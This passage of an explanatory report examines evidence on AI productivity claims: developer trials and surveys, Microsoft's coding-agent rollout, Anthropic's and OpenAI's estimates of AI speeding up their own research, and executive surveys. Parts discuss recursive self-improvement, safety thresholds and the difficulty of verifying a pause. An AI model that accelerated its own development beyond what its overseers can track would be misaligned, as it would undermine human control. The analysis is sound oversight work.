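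The trial's tools are out of date, which is a good reason to ignore the 19% when judging a current tool, but a much weaker reason to ignore the finding that skilled people misjudged the effect of AI on their own work by about 40 points, after many hours of using it. That finding came from only 16 people, though, and a sceptic who subtracted 40 points from every later self-report would be as arbitrary as someone who believed them all.

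### What technical workers reported in 2026

By early 2026, self-reports had risen far above any of the trial results. Respondents to METR's survey claimed, at the median, that AI multiplied their speed by 3 and the value of their work by 1.4 to 2. They included 87 software engineers, but most of the others were researchers, academics, students, founders and managers, so many respondents do different work from the developers in the trials.

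The value figure is a range because METR asked about value in three ways. One question was how many months it would have taken to deliver equally valuable work without AI. Another was how many copies of the respondent, all without AI, a team would have to hire as a replacement. METR wrote two of the questions so that the answers would roughly match, but they did not, so people probably have no settled number in mind when they answer.

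When asked the same question about each date, the median respondent put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. March 2025 fell in the middle of the trial that measured a slowdown. The respondents and the trial participants did different work, so the 1.3 figure is not necessarily wrong. But the respondents were recalling an effect from a year earlier, and the trial participants had misjudged the effect while it was happening.

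METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR weakly favours the explanation that they knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement and corrected for it. They may also have corrected too much, or their work may have suited AI less well. If METR's preferred explanation is right, other respondents would probably lower their answers too if they knew the evidence.

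Besides the two people whose public work led METR to judge their claims too high, five others had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value. Two of the five described results that seemed doubtful given what agents could do at the time. A third appeared to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, though METR suspected the gain was more in quantity than in value. The last two gave too little detail to judge. A tenfold gain in value was not confirmed in any of the seven cases. Even so, METR does not find the median answers implausible.

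The same tilt appears across the wider literature. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) reviewed 45 papers on coding assistants and classified 167 results from those that dealt directly with productivity. Of the results based on developers' perceptions, 71% were positive, compared with 55% of those based on objective measures. Of the results tested statistically, 54% were positive, compared with 81% of those described only as tendencies. The review counts the direction of results and ignores their size, so it cannot show how much AI helps. It does show that readers who mostly see surveys will get a more favourable picture than those who mostly see measurements.

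### Microsoft's rollout of coding agents

The best measurement of 2026 tools among these studies comes from inside Microsoft. Use of Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, two coding agents that programmers direct by typing commands, grew rapidly there in January 2026. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) estimates the effect on engineers' output.

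Engineers were not randomly assigned to use the agents, so the researchers had to construct a comparison. They took active engineers who used an agent between 5 and 11 January, and ten groups of colleagues who never used one. They fitted a statistical model to data from the 15 months before the rollout to estimate how the output of the ten groups moved together with that of the adopters. They then used the model and the ten groups' output to predict how much the adopters would have produced without agents. Up to the end of April, the adopters merged 24% more pull requests than predicted, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. The gain showed no clear sign of fading over the four months. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis as if the rollout had happened in October 2025 and found an effect of about −1%, close to the expected zero.

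The 24% is closer to the extra gain from adding agents than to the full effect of AI, because Microsoft's engineers had already had Copilot in their code editors for several years. The total gain over working without AI may be larger. But engineers who start using a new tool in its first week are unusual. If they were about to have a productive spring anyway, the estimate is too high, and the October check would not reveal it. A merged pull request is also only a step towards a finished product. As the first section described, Chen and Stratton found no significant rise in finished pieces of work after firms adopted agents.

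The researchers also compared each engineer's output across weeks. In weeks with five or more days of agent use, engineers merged 50% more pull requests than in weeks with none. With three days of use, the difference was 15%. The agent may not have caused all of this difference, because an engineer who has a week free for coding will both use the agent more and finish more code. Murphy-Hill and colleagues treat the result as an association for a similar reason. They also found a gain of 25% in weeks with Copilot CLI and 11% in weeks with Claude Code. All three researchers acknowledge that they work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot, so this comparison between products deserves more caution than the main result.

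Their data on who tried Copilot CLI are some of the best evidence on adoption pressure. The strongest predictor was whether colleagues were already using it. Where more than a quarter of the engineers under the same senior manager had used it in the past two weeks, an engineer's odds of trying it were about three times as high as where none had. The odds were 82% higher if the engineer's own manager used it. Influence doesn't explain all of this, because similar people tend to work together, and watching a colleague succeed with a tool is a sensible reason to try it. Still, engineers appear to have adopted the agent largely because their colleagues had, and they did so months before anyone estimated the 24%.

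### Tools in late 2026

The measured effects are easier to compare as changes in the amount of work done in the same time.

| People | Tools | Measured result | Work done in the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancers writing a toy server | Copilot, 2022 | 55.8% less time | 126% more |
| Developers at three companies | Copilot, 2022–23 | 26% more pull requests | 26% more |
| 16 experienced open-source developers | Cursor and other tools, early 2025 | 19% more time | 16% less |
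| Ten of the same developers | Agents and other tools, late 2025 | 18% less time | 22% more |
| 47 other open-source developers | Agents and other tools, late 2025 | 4% less time | 4% more |
| Early adopters at Microsoft | Command-line agents, early 2026 | 24% more merged pull requests | 24% more, on top of older AI tools |

None of these results covers the tools that programmers were using by December 2026. The newest data end in April, and the models have improved since. Even the 24% figure can't be assumed to hold for the newer tools, and it is probably too low for people who have reorganised their work around agents. The evidence for higher figures is mainly self-reports. AI may double the value of these people's work, as the higher answers in METR's survey suggest, but this is unproven. AI may also make someone three times as fast on the tasks they hand to it, but the claim that a whole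 team produces three times as much finished software goes well beyond these measurements.

In 2023, Copilot almost certainly did not raise developers' overall productivity by Nadella's 55%, and the experiment behind that figure could not have shown that it did. A programmer who uses agents every day in late 2026, however, could easily be gaining more than 55%.

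## Anthropic and OpenAI on the speed of their own research

In 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published figures on how much AI speeds up their own work. Outsiders can rarely check these figures. Rivals have more reason to watch them than ordinary sales claims, because a laboratory whose AI helps it build better AI could keep extending its lead. Neither company says it has reached the extreme case, recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and trains its own successor.

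### Anthropic's staff survey

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it offered only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which covers the model's abilities and safety tests, mentions a survey in which technical staff estimated how much more productive they were with the model than without any AI. The answers varied widely, with a geometric mean (an average less affected by very high answers than the ordinary mean) of about fourfold. Anthropic wrote that it took the figure seriously and that the figure matched the company's own experience.

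Yet Anthropic also estimated that AI was making its overall progress less than twice as fast. Promising ideas have to be tested at scale, which takes computing power, and speeding up researchers doesn't provide more of it. Anthropic thought that doubling the speed of its progress by making staff more productive would take an uplift roughly ten times as large as the one they reported.

A doubling matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous AI abilities, sets a warning threshold at the point where AI compresses about two years of AI progress into one. A reader who mistook the staff figure of 4 for the pace of progress would conclude that Anthropic had reached double its threshold.

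Anthropic combines many benchmarks into a single score, its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and compares how fast the score rises in different periods. The score recently rose 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where Anthropic drew the line between the periods. Anthropic interviewed the people involved and attributed the gains to human research, but it withheld the details as too sensitive to publish.

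The system card also reports that, in the first weeks of use, several staff members said Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. Anthropic followed up each claim and found that the contribution was real, but smaller or of a different kind than it first seemed. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic admits that it checked only favourable claims, so it would not have found any contributions that people had underrated.

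A separate survey of 18 people asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. One thought it already could, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to after three more months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as they had for the previous model. It relied mainly on a judgement by the official in charge of the policy, based on daily use of the model, that the threshold had not been reached. Anthropic was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

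In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the staff survey in it gave little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the small sample, the framing of the questions and people's difficulty judging their own productivity gains.

### Eight times as much code

The most widely repeated figures came from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. Between April and June, a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025.

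Anthropic warned that the eightfold figure was "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. The figure isn't inflated as a count of lines, but its baseline is easy to misquote. Anthropic's own introduction gives the baseline as 2021–2025 instead of 2024, and *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives it as the first quarter of 2023. The article's error matters little, because output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024.

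The 80% figure is even weaker evidence about productivity. An engineer who used to spend a tenth of the day typing code could hand all of it to Claude and become only 11% more productive. The share also depends on what counts as code. Anthropic's leaders had publicly put it at 90% or more, which includes scripts and experiments that never reach the company's products. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar claim earlier, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that AI wrote roughly 50% of merged code, though perhaps close to 90% of all useful code.

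The June paper also gives more detail on the survey figure of 4, or at least on a very similar poll. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 research employees how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with no AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about 4 times as much. The wording is a sensible attempt to leave out "Cadillac tasks", which people take on only because AI makes them easy. In Anthropic's example of such work, Claude made more than 800 fixes to a class of errors, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic expected the true uplift to be "somewhat lower" than the poll result, since many respondents may not have thought hard about the question and METR had found that developers overestimate their gains.

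One of Anthropic's tests shows how much the choice of cases can matter. Researchers found 129 moments at which a colleague working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed a model the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which judged the suggestions and could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's 64% of the time. For 127 other moments, where the human had made a strong move, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time, a result Anthropic reports in a footnote.

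The paper does go beyond its evidence in one place, where Anthropic writes that today's models increasingly let a company of 100 people do what would otherwise take 1,000. Part of this is a forecast, but nothing in the paper supports a tenfold gain for a whole company. Anthropic's own staff, who had the best models and knew them well, reported a fourfold gain. Anthropic also found that human code review had become a bottleneck, much as Chen and Stratton found in ordinary firms.

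### Converting code into research speed

Kwa tried to work out what eight times as much code means for everything a researcher does. The simplest version of the calculation is

U = M^β

Here M is the factor by which code output rose, β is the share of working time that researchers spent coding before AI, and U is researcher uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies the effective work of a laboratory's researchers. Like METR's example of documents and pull requests, the formula assumes that more of one kind of work is worth less without more of the other. If coding took half of researchers' time and AI helped with nothing else, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.83.

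Kwa found that the answer depends little on how well extra code can substitute for other work, such as planning experiments. If extra code is of little use without more planning, researchers will spend less time coding and more time planning, so AI must have made coding much faster for output to rise eightfold. If extra code is a good substitute for planning, they will code nearly all day, and a smaller speed-up per hour would explain the eightfold rise. U is 2.75 in a case where AI makes coding 23 times faster and 2.91 in one where it makes coding about five times faster. If AI helps much more with unimportant code than with important code, U falls to between 2.33 and 2.66.

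All of this assumes that a new line of code does as much as an old one, but AI tends to write wordier code. In METR's first trial, ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI, and they wrote about 1.83 times as many lines when allowed to use it (95% interval 1.22 to 2.57). If the same is true at Anthropic, the eightfold rise is about 4.4-fold after adjusting for wordiness, and Kwa's estimate of U falls to between 1.84 and 2.08.

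Kwa doubts that wordiness explains so much. Code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, 5.8 times in early 2026 and 8 times in the spring. AI already wrote most of the code at the start of this period, so its wordiness can't account for most of the later growth. Researchers may also be writing barely useful code, or coding more because it has become fun, which would make the simple estimate of 2.83 too high. But that estimate rises to 3.22 if AI makes the rest of their work even 1.3 times as productive. Kwa settles on about 2.5.

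The share of time spent on coding probably matters more than any of these adjustments. Kwa chose 50% because it was roughly the median of what colleagues thought reasonable, and says a fuller analysis should vary it. With the simple formula, a share of 30% gives an uplift of 1.9, and a share of 70% gives 4.3. A share of 30% combined with wordier code gives about 1.6. The claim that uplift exceeded 2 is therefore plausible, but less robust than it appears when only the other assumptions are varied.

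Researcher uplift still isn't research speed, because experiments need compute. Kwa takes a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research:

research speed = U^0.55 × C^0.45

C is the factor by which compute for experiments has grown. Kwa holds it at 1 to isolate AI's contribution, so an uplift of 2.83 makes research 1.77 times as fast, or 1.4 to 1.5 times after allowing for wordier code. Kwa doesn't find even 1.77 reassuring, because uplift is growing and compute is tripling every year. In this formula, the growth in compute alone multiplies research speed by about 1.6 a year.

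### Greenblatt's reply to the survey figure

Greenblatt had already used the formula to reply to the system card, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Greenblatt first considers what "4x" means. It could mean that Anthropic would do equally well without any AI if its employees did everything four times as fast, including meetings, thinking and writing. That is a much stronger claim than saying employees would take four times as long to do last week's tasks by hand, which is only uplift on new tasks.

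Greenblatt thought the strong reading very unlikely to be true. The reply gives a rough guess of 1.55 for researcher uplift, or 1.75 for research engineering alone, with low confidence in both. An uplift of 4 would have shortened Greenblatt's median estimate of the time until AI fully automates coding from four years to about 1.3.

The reply then goes one step further than Kwa, from research speed to overall AI progress. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to research, which produces better methods, and one-third to larger training runs, which AI-assisted researchers don't speed up. So

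overall progress = ⅔ × research speed + ⅓

An uplift of 4 makes research about 2.15 times as fast and overall progress about 1.75 times as fast. The table shows the results of the same two formulas for the other estimates, with compute for experiments held constant.

| Estimate | Researcher uplift | Research speed | Overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's own guess | 1.55 | 1.27 | 1.18 |
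| Kwa, allowing for wordier code | 1.84–2.08 | 1.40–1.50 | 1.27–1.33 |
| Kwa, with new code as good as old | 2.83 | 1.77 | 1.51 |
| Anthropic's staff survey | 4 | 2.15 | 1.75 |
| Uplift needed to double research speed | 3.5 | 2 | 1.67 |
| Uplift needed to double overall progress | 5.3 | 2.5 | 2 |

Kwa's 1.77 is the speed of research after an uplift of 2.83, and Greenblatt's 1.75 is the pace of overall progress after an uplift of 4, so the similar numbers don't mean that the two agree. Kwa suggests that Anthropic might reach its threshold at an uplift of about 3.5, because Kwa compares the threshold with research speed. But Anthropic defines the threshold by the pace of AI progress, so the right comparison is Greenblatt's figure of 5.3.

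The exponents are guesses as well. Greenblatt considers it somewhat plausible that the exponent on researcher uplift is as low as 0.3 or as high as 0.7. At those values, an uplift of 4 would make overall progress 1.3 or 2.1 times as fast, so the same survey answer could fall on either side of the threshold.

Anthropic's claim that doubling the speed of overall progress would take ten times the reported uplift is hard to reconcile with any of this. An uplift of 40 would make progress more than five times as fast by Greenblatt's formulas. Greenblatt suggested two explanations. Anthropic may have its own, much less worrying model of AI progress, which it should publish or let outsiders review. Or the survey answers may mostly reflect respondents' general impressions, so an answer of 40 would not mean an uplift of 40.

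In discussing its test scores, Anthropic had written that any help from AI in building Mythos Preview must have come from older models, so faster progress up to that point was little evidence about the new one. Greenblatt also objected to this argument, saying that if weaker models had already sped up the work, a stronger one should speed it up more.

The survey's figure of 4 probably overstated researcher uplift in April. It was self-reported and well above both Kwa's and Greenblatt's estimates, and Anthropic later expected the true figure to be lower. The system card did not give the survey question, so readers could not tell which kind of uplift the staff had in mind. The claim that overall progress had not doubled was much more cautious, and on Greenblatt's main assumptions it would have been true even if the survey figure had been exactly right.

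### OpenAI's agent-workdays

OpenAI published figures on an input to its research, the amount of work its agents were doing. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day, and the heaviest-using tenth more than $7,000.

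An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that 3.1 agent-workdays come to 24.8 hours of running time, added up across agents that often work at once. Three agents that spend eight hours failing to fix the same bug count as three agent-workdays, while an agent that finishes two days of human work in an hour counts as an eighth of one. The figure could therefore be far above or far below the amount of human labour that agents replace. OpenAI did not inflate the figure, since it did not present it as a gain in output, but the word "workday" makes it easy to read it as one.

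OpenAI included several warnings. It expected overall progress to grow more slowly than these measures, because the tasks hardest to automate will become the bottleneck. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since records began in January 2025, but OpenAI's compute had also grown a lot. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. Planning was a tiny part of what agents did. OpenAI nevertheless announced that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction.

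In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated how often agents succeeded without help. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents did best at monitoring training runs, where they succeeded 79% of the time, but they succeeded only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, quoted OpenAI's view that humans are "still central to AI development".

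These rates are more informative than agent-workdays because they measure finished work. But they cover only tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, and researchers presumably withhold some work they expect agents to fail at. As agents improve, people will give them harder tasks, which lowers the average. A rate that doubles in seven months despite this is fairly strong evidence that agents are improving, but it doesn't show how much faster OpenAI's research is going.

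Forum user Grendel1209 (2026) pointed out in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that, in the November data, code per person at OpenAI had risen about eightfold, as it had at Anthropic, but experiments per researcher had almost stopped growing. If experiments are what advances AI research, most of the extra code may be contributing little. A shortage of compute could also produce this pattern, and the experiments may have become larger or better chosen.

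### Later evidence of larger gains

By the autumn, the better-supported worry was that Anthropic's official estimate had been too low. From August to October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined the company's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on tasks with clear goals about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

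The estimate rests largely on Anthropic's combined benchmark score, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) noted that METR was confident that growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, although other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025.

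Running Greenblatt's formulas backwards from this result, which METR did not do, gives an estimate of researcher uplift. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, AI alone makes progress 1.8 times as fast. That requires research to go 2.2 times as fast, and so a researcher uplift of about 4.2. The figure that looked inflated in April would then have been about right by October, with newer models. But METR's range of 1.3 to 3 translates into uplifts from 1.75 to more than 9, so an uplift of 4.2 is possible but has not been measured. Faster progress on benchmarks may also overstate progress on messier work.

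There are other reasons for caution. METR's estimate of the acceleration fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. The trend could also include a single jump. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump with Mythos, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate, fitted quite well.

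Readers also can't check most of the evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's report, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative. It told METR it wanted to keep out material "that could accelerate other AI developers". Competitors can therefore read that an outside evaluator believes Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace, but they can't tell how Anthropic did it or how good the evidence is.

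Anthropic's public statements had been firmer than its private ones. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research but had not yet doubled its pace. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's unpublished version put the central estimate of the speedup just below a factor of 2 and added that it had plausibly passed 2 already. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

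This is the opposite of an inflated claim. A company that sells AI gains from a high figure, but if it has also promised to treat a certain pace as a warning sign, it has some reason to prefer a figure just below that pace. Nobody has shown that Anthropic chose its wording for this reason, and its private estimate was below 2. Still, anyone who lowered every figure from Anthropic because it sells AI would have adjusted this one in the wrong direction.

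### How others used the figures

Commentators and journalists quickly dropped some of the detail. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports in its one-sentence summary that Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but omits METR's limit to tasks with clear goals. The technology investor Tomasz Tunguz wrote that the market hears OpenAI's 3.1 as a threefold leap in productivity, while a finance chief would see a company paying for a second and third shift. Tunguz gives no evidence for his claim about the market, but his distinction is right, because extra shifts are only worth having if they produce something.

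In an essay on the business value of its models, OpenAI repeated the figure of 3.1 agent-workdays as an example of how better models let customers take on work they could not afford before. The essay said that people still set research priorities. But its sales argument rests on a measure of how much AI OpenAI's researchers use, which would rise even if the agents got nothing done.

In early November, Anthropic also told investors, in the filing for its planned share sale, that it "may imminently meet" its safety threshold for dramatic acceleration. With a statement like this, a company warns investors about a risk and also tells them that its main product is improving very fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued from METR's findings that Anthropic had already met the threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and had not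 seen the redacted evidence.

It is harder to show that any rival sped up because of these figures. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, claimed in April that OpenAI's models were writing or helping to write a similar share of its code, which suggests that the two companies compete over such numbers. But OpenAI announced in the autumn of 2025, months before Anthropic published the survey result, that it aimed to build an automated research intern. Both companies were already trying to automate their research, and each could see the other's models improving. It is also unclear how far officials acted on the figures.

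The effect on forecasts is better documented. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that METR's report had led many people to expect powerful AI sooner. Mowshowitz thought such rapid progress would probably end badly, but that it might not happen if the laboratories were stopped or the estimates were wrong. An executive at a competing laboratory could read METR's report and conclude that their own laboratory had to move faster.

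### The call for a way to pause

Both companies published their figures alongside arguments for caution. OpenAI wrote that it did not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely and that companies should have to track their progress towards it publicly. It also wrote that it had recently paused some training after a security incident. Fortune (2026) reported the 3.1 figure together with warnings from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who called for a slowdown and binding safety rules. In the same month, Amodei urged the industry to slow down.

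In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had made the fullest case that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause the development of the most advanced AI, so that safety research and public institutions could catch up. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* put both the 80% figure and the need for brakes in its headline. Anthropic treated the figures as evidence that the brakes might soon be needed.

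Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if the other leading developers did so too and each could verify that the rest had stopped. It thought a pause by one laboratory would mostly change who was in front, and that a badly designed slowdown could let the least cautious developers catch up. This is how a competitor in a race reasons, and the offer requires nothing of Anthropic until others agree. But the reasoning is probably correct about a pause by Anthropic alone, since OpenAI and others would have carried on.

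The hard part of a pause agreement would be verifying it. Anthropic pointed out that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, that they use general-purpose equipment, and that a developer who secretly continued could take the lead. The American analysts who disproved the missile gap knew what a launch site looked like. Governments have built ways to verify arms treaties, but Anthropic noted that this took decades, and it did not think the world had that long. The parties would also have to settle what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides. If the trigger were a doubling in the pace of progress, they would need to agree on how to measure it, and in November METR and Anthropic could not say with confidence whether Anthropic had already reached that point.

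## Executives' claims and their companies' results

Most companies buy AI instead of building it. Their executives talk about it on earnings calls, the quarterly conference calls that listed companies hold for investors, where they speak under their own names to people who may buy the company's shares. They also answer surveys by central banks and universities, which publish the responses as totals and averages. Executives have much less to gain from exaggerating in a survey, so the surveys are a rough check on what they tell investors.

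*AI and Productivity* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, examined about 490,000 earnings-call transcripts from 5,198 companies between 2000 and 2025. The researchers picked out sentences about productivity and classified them with a language model. By the end of 2025, about 15% of these sentences mentioned AI, up from almost none before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Of the sentences that mentioned AI, 95% described productivity as rising, compared with 75% of the rest.

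About 95% of the AI sentences also referred to future gains, so executives were mostly making forecasts, not reporting results. Their optimism is hard to call inflated in the strict sense, because nobody can yet compare a forecast for 2028 with what happened. But we can compare it with what executives say about the same subject in private.

### The survey of 6,000 executives

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in four countries between November 2025 and January 2026. The US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) published the paper in February and a revised version in March. Executives said how AI had affected their firm's sales per employee over the past three years, choosing from five answers ranging from a fall of more than 5% to a rise of more than 5%. They answered the same question about the number of employees,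 and then about the next three years.

| | US | UK | Germany | Australia | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 78% | 71% | 65% | 59% | 69% |
| No effect on productivity so far | 91% | 89% | 91% | 79% | 89% |
| No effect on jobs so far | 89% | 89% | 95% | 81% | over 90% |
| Average productivity gain expected over three years | 2.3% | 1.9% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 1.4% |

The researchers calculated averages by counting a small effect as 2.5% and a large one as 7.5%. The average gain over the past three years was 0.29%, or about 2.6% among firms that reported any effect. Executives also expected AI to reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three years. In the UK at least, they expected most of this reduction to come from less hiring.

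The 89% figure is better evidence that gains were too small to notice in sales than that AI did nothing. An executive who suspects a gain of half a per cent would probably choose "no impact", and sales per employee vary for so many reasons that few people could pick out a small effect of AI. The survey also ended in January 2026, before most of the year's new coding agents were released, so it is a poor guide to the tools available in December.

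Published figures for the same survey differ slightly. Yotzov and colleagues wrote in the first version of their paper that "more than 80 percent" of firms saw no impact on jobs or productivity, and changed the figure to nine in ten in the revised version. Rogelberg (2026), in *Thousands of CEOs admit AI had no impact on employment or productivity*, put the share at nearly 90%, though many of the respondents the headline calls CEOs were finance chiefs and other managers.

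Both in private and in public, executives expect more from AI in future than they have seen so far. But the gains they expect in private are much smaller than their earnings calls suggest. A gain of 1.4% over three years is less than half a per cent a year, and 60% of executives expected no gain at all.

### The survey of finance chiefs

A second NBER paper is easy to confuse with the first, because the Atlanta branch of the US central bank helped with both and the surveys overlapped in time. For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), researchers surveyed nearly 750 financial executives at American companies and estimated the productivity gain from AI in two ways. They asked directly how much AI had changed output per worker. They also asked how much AI had changed revenue and how much it had changed the number of employees, and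 then calculated

implied gain = revenue growth due to AI − employment growth due to AI

An executive who thinks AI added 1% to revenue and cut staff by 0.5% therefore has an implied gain of 1.5%.

| | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Gain the executives reported | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Gain implied by their answers on revenue and staff | 0.6% | 1.8% |

The lower figures, which the paper's summary calls "measured", come from the same executives' estimates of what AI did to revenue and staff, not from company accounts. The survey therefore compares two beliefs held by the same people. For 2025, their general impression of AI was three times as favourable as their more specific answers.

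Baslandze and colleagues think the main reason is that better work takes time to bring in revenue. They point out that the gain executives reported for 2025 is about the same as the implied gain for 2026, as would happen if revenue arrived a year late. This is possible, but the 2026 figure is a forecast, and the same pattern would appear if executives always expected the revenue to arrive next year.

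There are at least two other explanations. Executives may notice the hours AI saves on particular tasks but overlook how little of the saved time goes into anything customers pay for, in which case they would be confusing speed uplift with value uplift. Or AI may have improved the work, but competition forced every firm to offer the improvement at the old price. Customers would then be better off, but revenue per worker would not reflect the improvement.

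The 0.29% from the larger survey is best compared with the 0.6%, since both depend on revenue per worker. Comparing it with the 1.8% would suggest a contradiction that comes largely from how the questions were worded. Even 0.6% in one year is higher than 0.29% in three, but both figures are small and the samples differ.

### Optimism, layoffs and share prices

Mark Ma, who teaches business at the University of Pittsburgh, describes a more direct comparison of executives' optimism with their companies' results in *90% of executives say AI hasn’t boosted productivity* (2026). A team at the university analysed the tone of managers' remarks about AI in about 10,000 earnings-call transcripts. The remarks were consistently optimistic, but the optimism had no significant relationship with productivity. Employees' comments about AI on Glassdoor, where people review their employers, were much more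 negative than their reviews in general, and these comments did track productivity.

The team also collected hundreds of announcements that American public companies made about AI investment and layoffs over five years. As announcements of AI investment became more frequent, so did announcements of job cuts attributed to AI. On average, a company's share price barely moved when it announced such cuts. There were exceptions, such as the payments company Block, whose shares jumped.

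Ma concludes that layoffs make employees fear AI, that this fear lowers productivity, and that cutting jobs in the name of AI is therefore self-defeating. Ma told the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette that employees' negative sentiment "is hurting productivity", in an interview the Miami Herald also ran as *As students protest artificial intelligence, Pitt professor cautions*. Ma's best evidence is that comments about AI became sharply more negative after companies announced AI layoffs. That is decent evidence that layoffs make employees fear AI, but the claim that their unhappiness lowers productivity rests on a correlation.

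Such a correlation cannot show which came first. A productive company can afford better training and fewer layoffs, which would make its staff happier about AI. Employees may also dislike AI because the tools they were given don't work, which would explain both the complaints and the poor results. Glassdoor reviews also have a selection effect, because people choose whether to write them. Axios' *When AI messaging outruns the implementation* (2026) notes this about a similar analysis.

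The finding about executives is also weaker than it sounds. If nearly all of them are optimistic, their optimism varies little from company to company, so it might not correlate with results even if it is well founded. Their remarks were mostly about the future, while the productivity figures describe the past. Investors probably cannot identify the productive companies by how warmly managers talk about AI, but the study does not show that the managers were wrong.

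AI investment and layoffs attributed to AI could have risen together because everything to do with AI became more common in those five years, and because companies found AI a more flattering explanation for job cuts than weak sales. A flat share price might mean that investors saw hidden costs, as Ma suggests. It might also mean that they had expected the cuts, or that worry about the company's health offset the benefit of lower wage bills.

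The team also observed that some companies laid people off before investing in AI, to free up money for it. Gibson (2026), in *Enterprises risk undermining AI returns*, reports that research by Gartner, a consultancy, found similar behaviour, with companies paying for AI partly by cutting administrative staff and costs. Layoffs made to pay for AI are not evidence that it raised productivity, but an outsider who sees a company buy AI and shrink its workforce will naturally infer that AI is doing the work of those who left.

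Similarly, in a survey described by Gartner (2026), about 80% of organisations trying out highly automated operations had reduced their workforce, but those with high returns had done so about as often as those with low returns.

### Klarna's 700 agents

The best-known claim of this kind came from Klarna, a Swedish payments company. In February 2024 it announced that a customer-service assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the total. Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents and that customers were as satisfied as before. It expected the assistant to add $40 million to that year's profit.

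OpenAI put the 700 agents in the headline of a customer story on its website, and newspapers in many countries repeated the number. Shares in Teleperformance, a large French call-centre operator, fell sharply the day after the announcement. The claim moved investors, though it rested on one month's figures from a company that was preparing to sell its own shares and so had good reason to look efficient.

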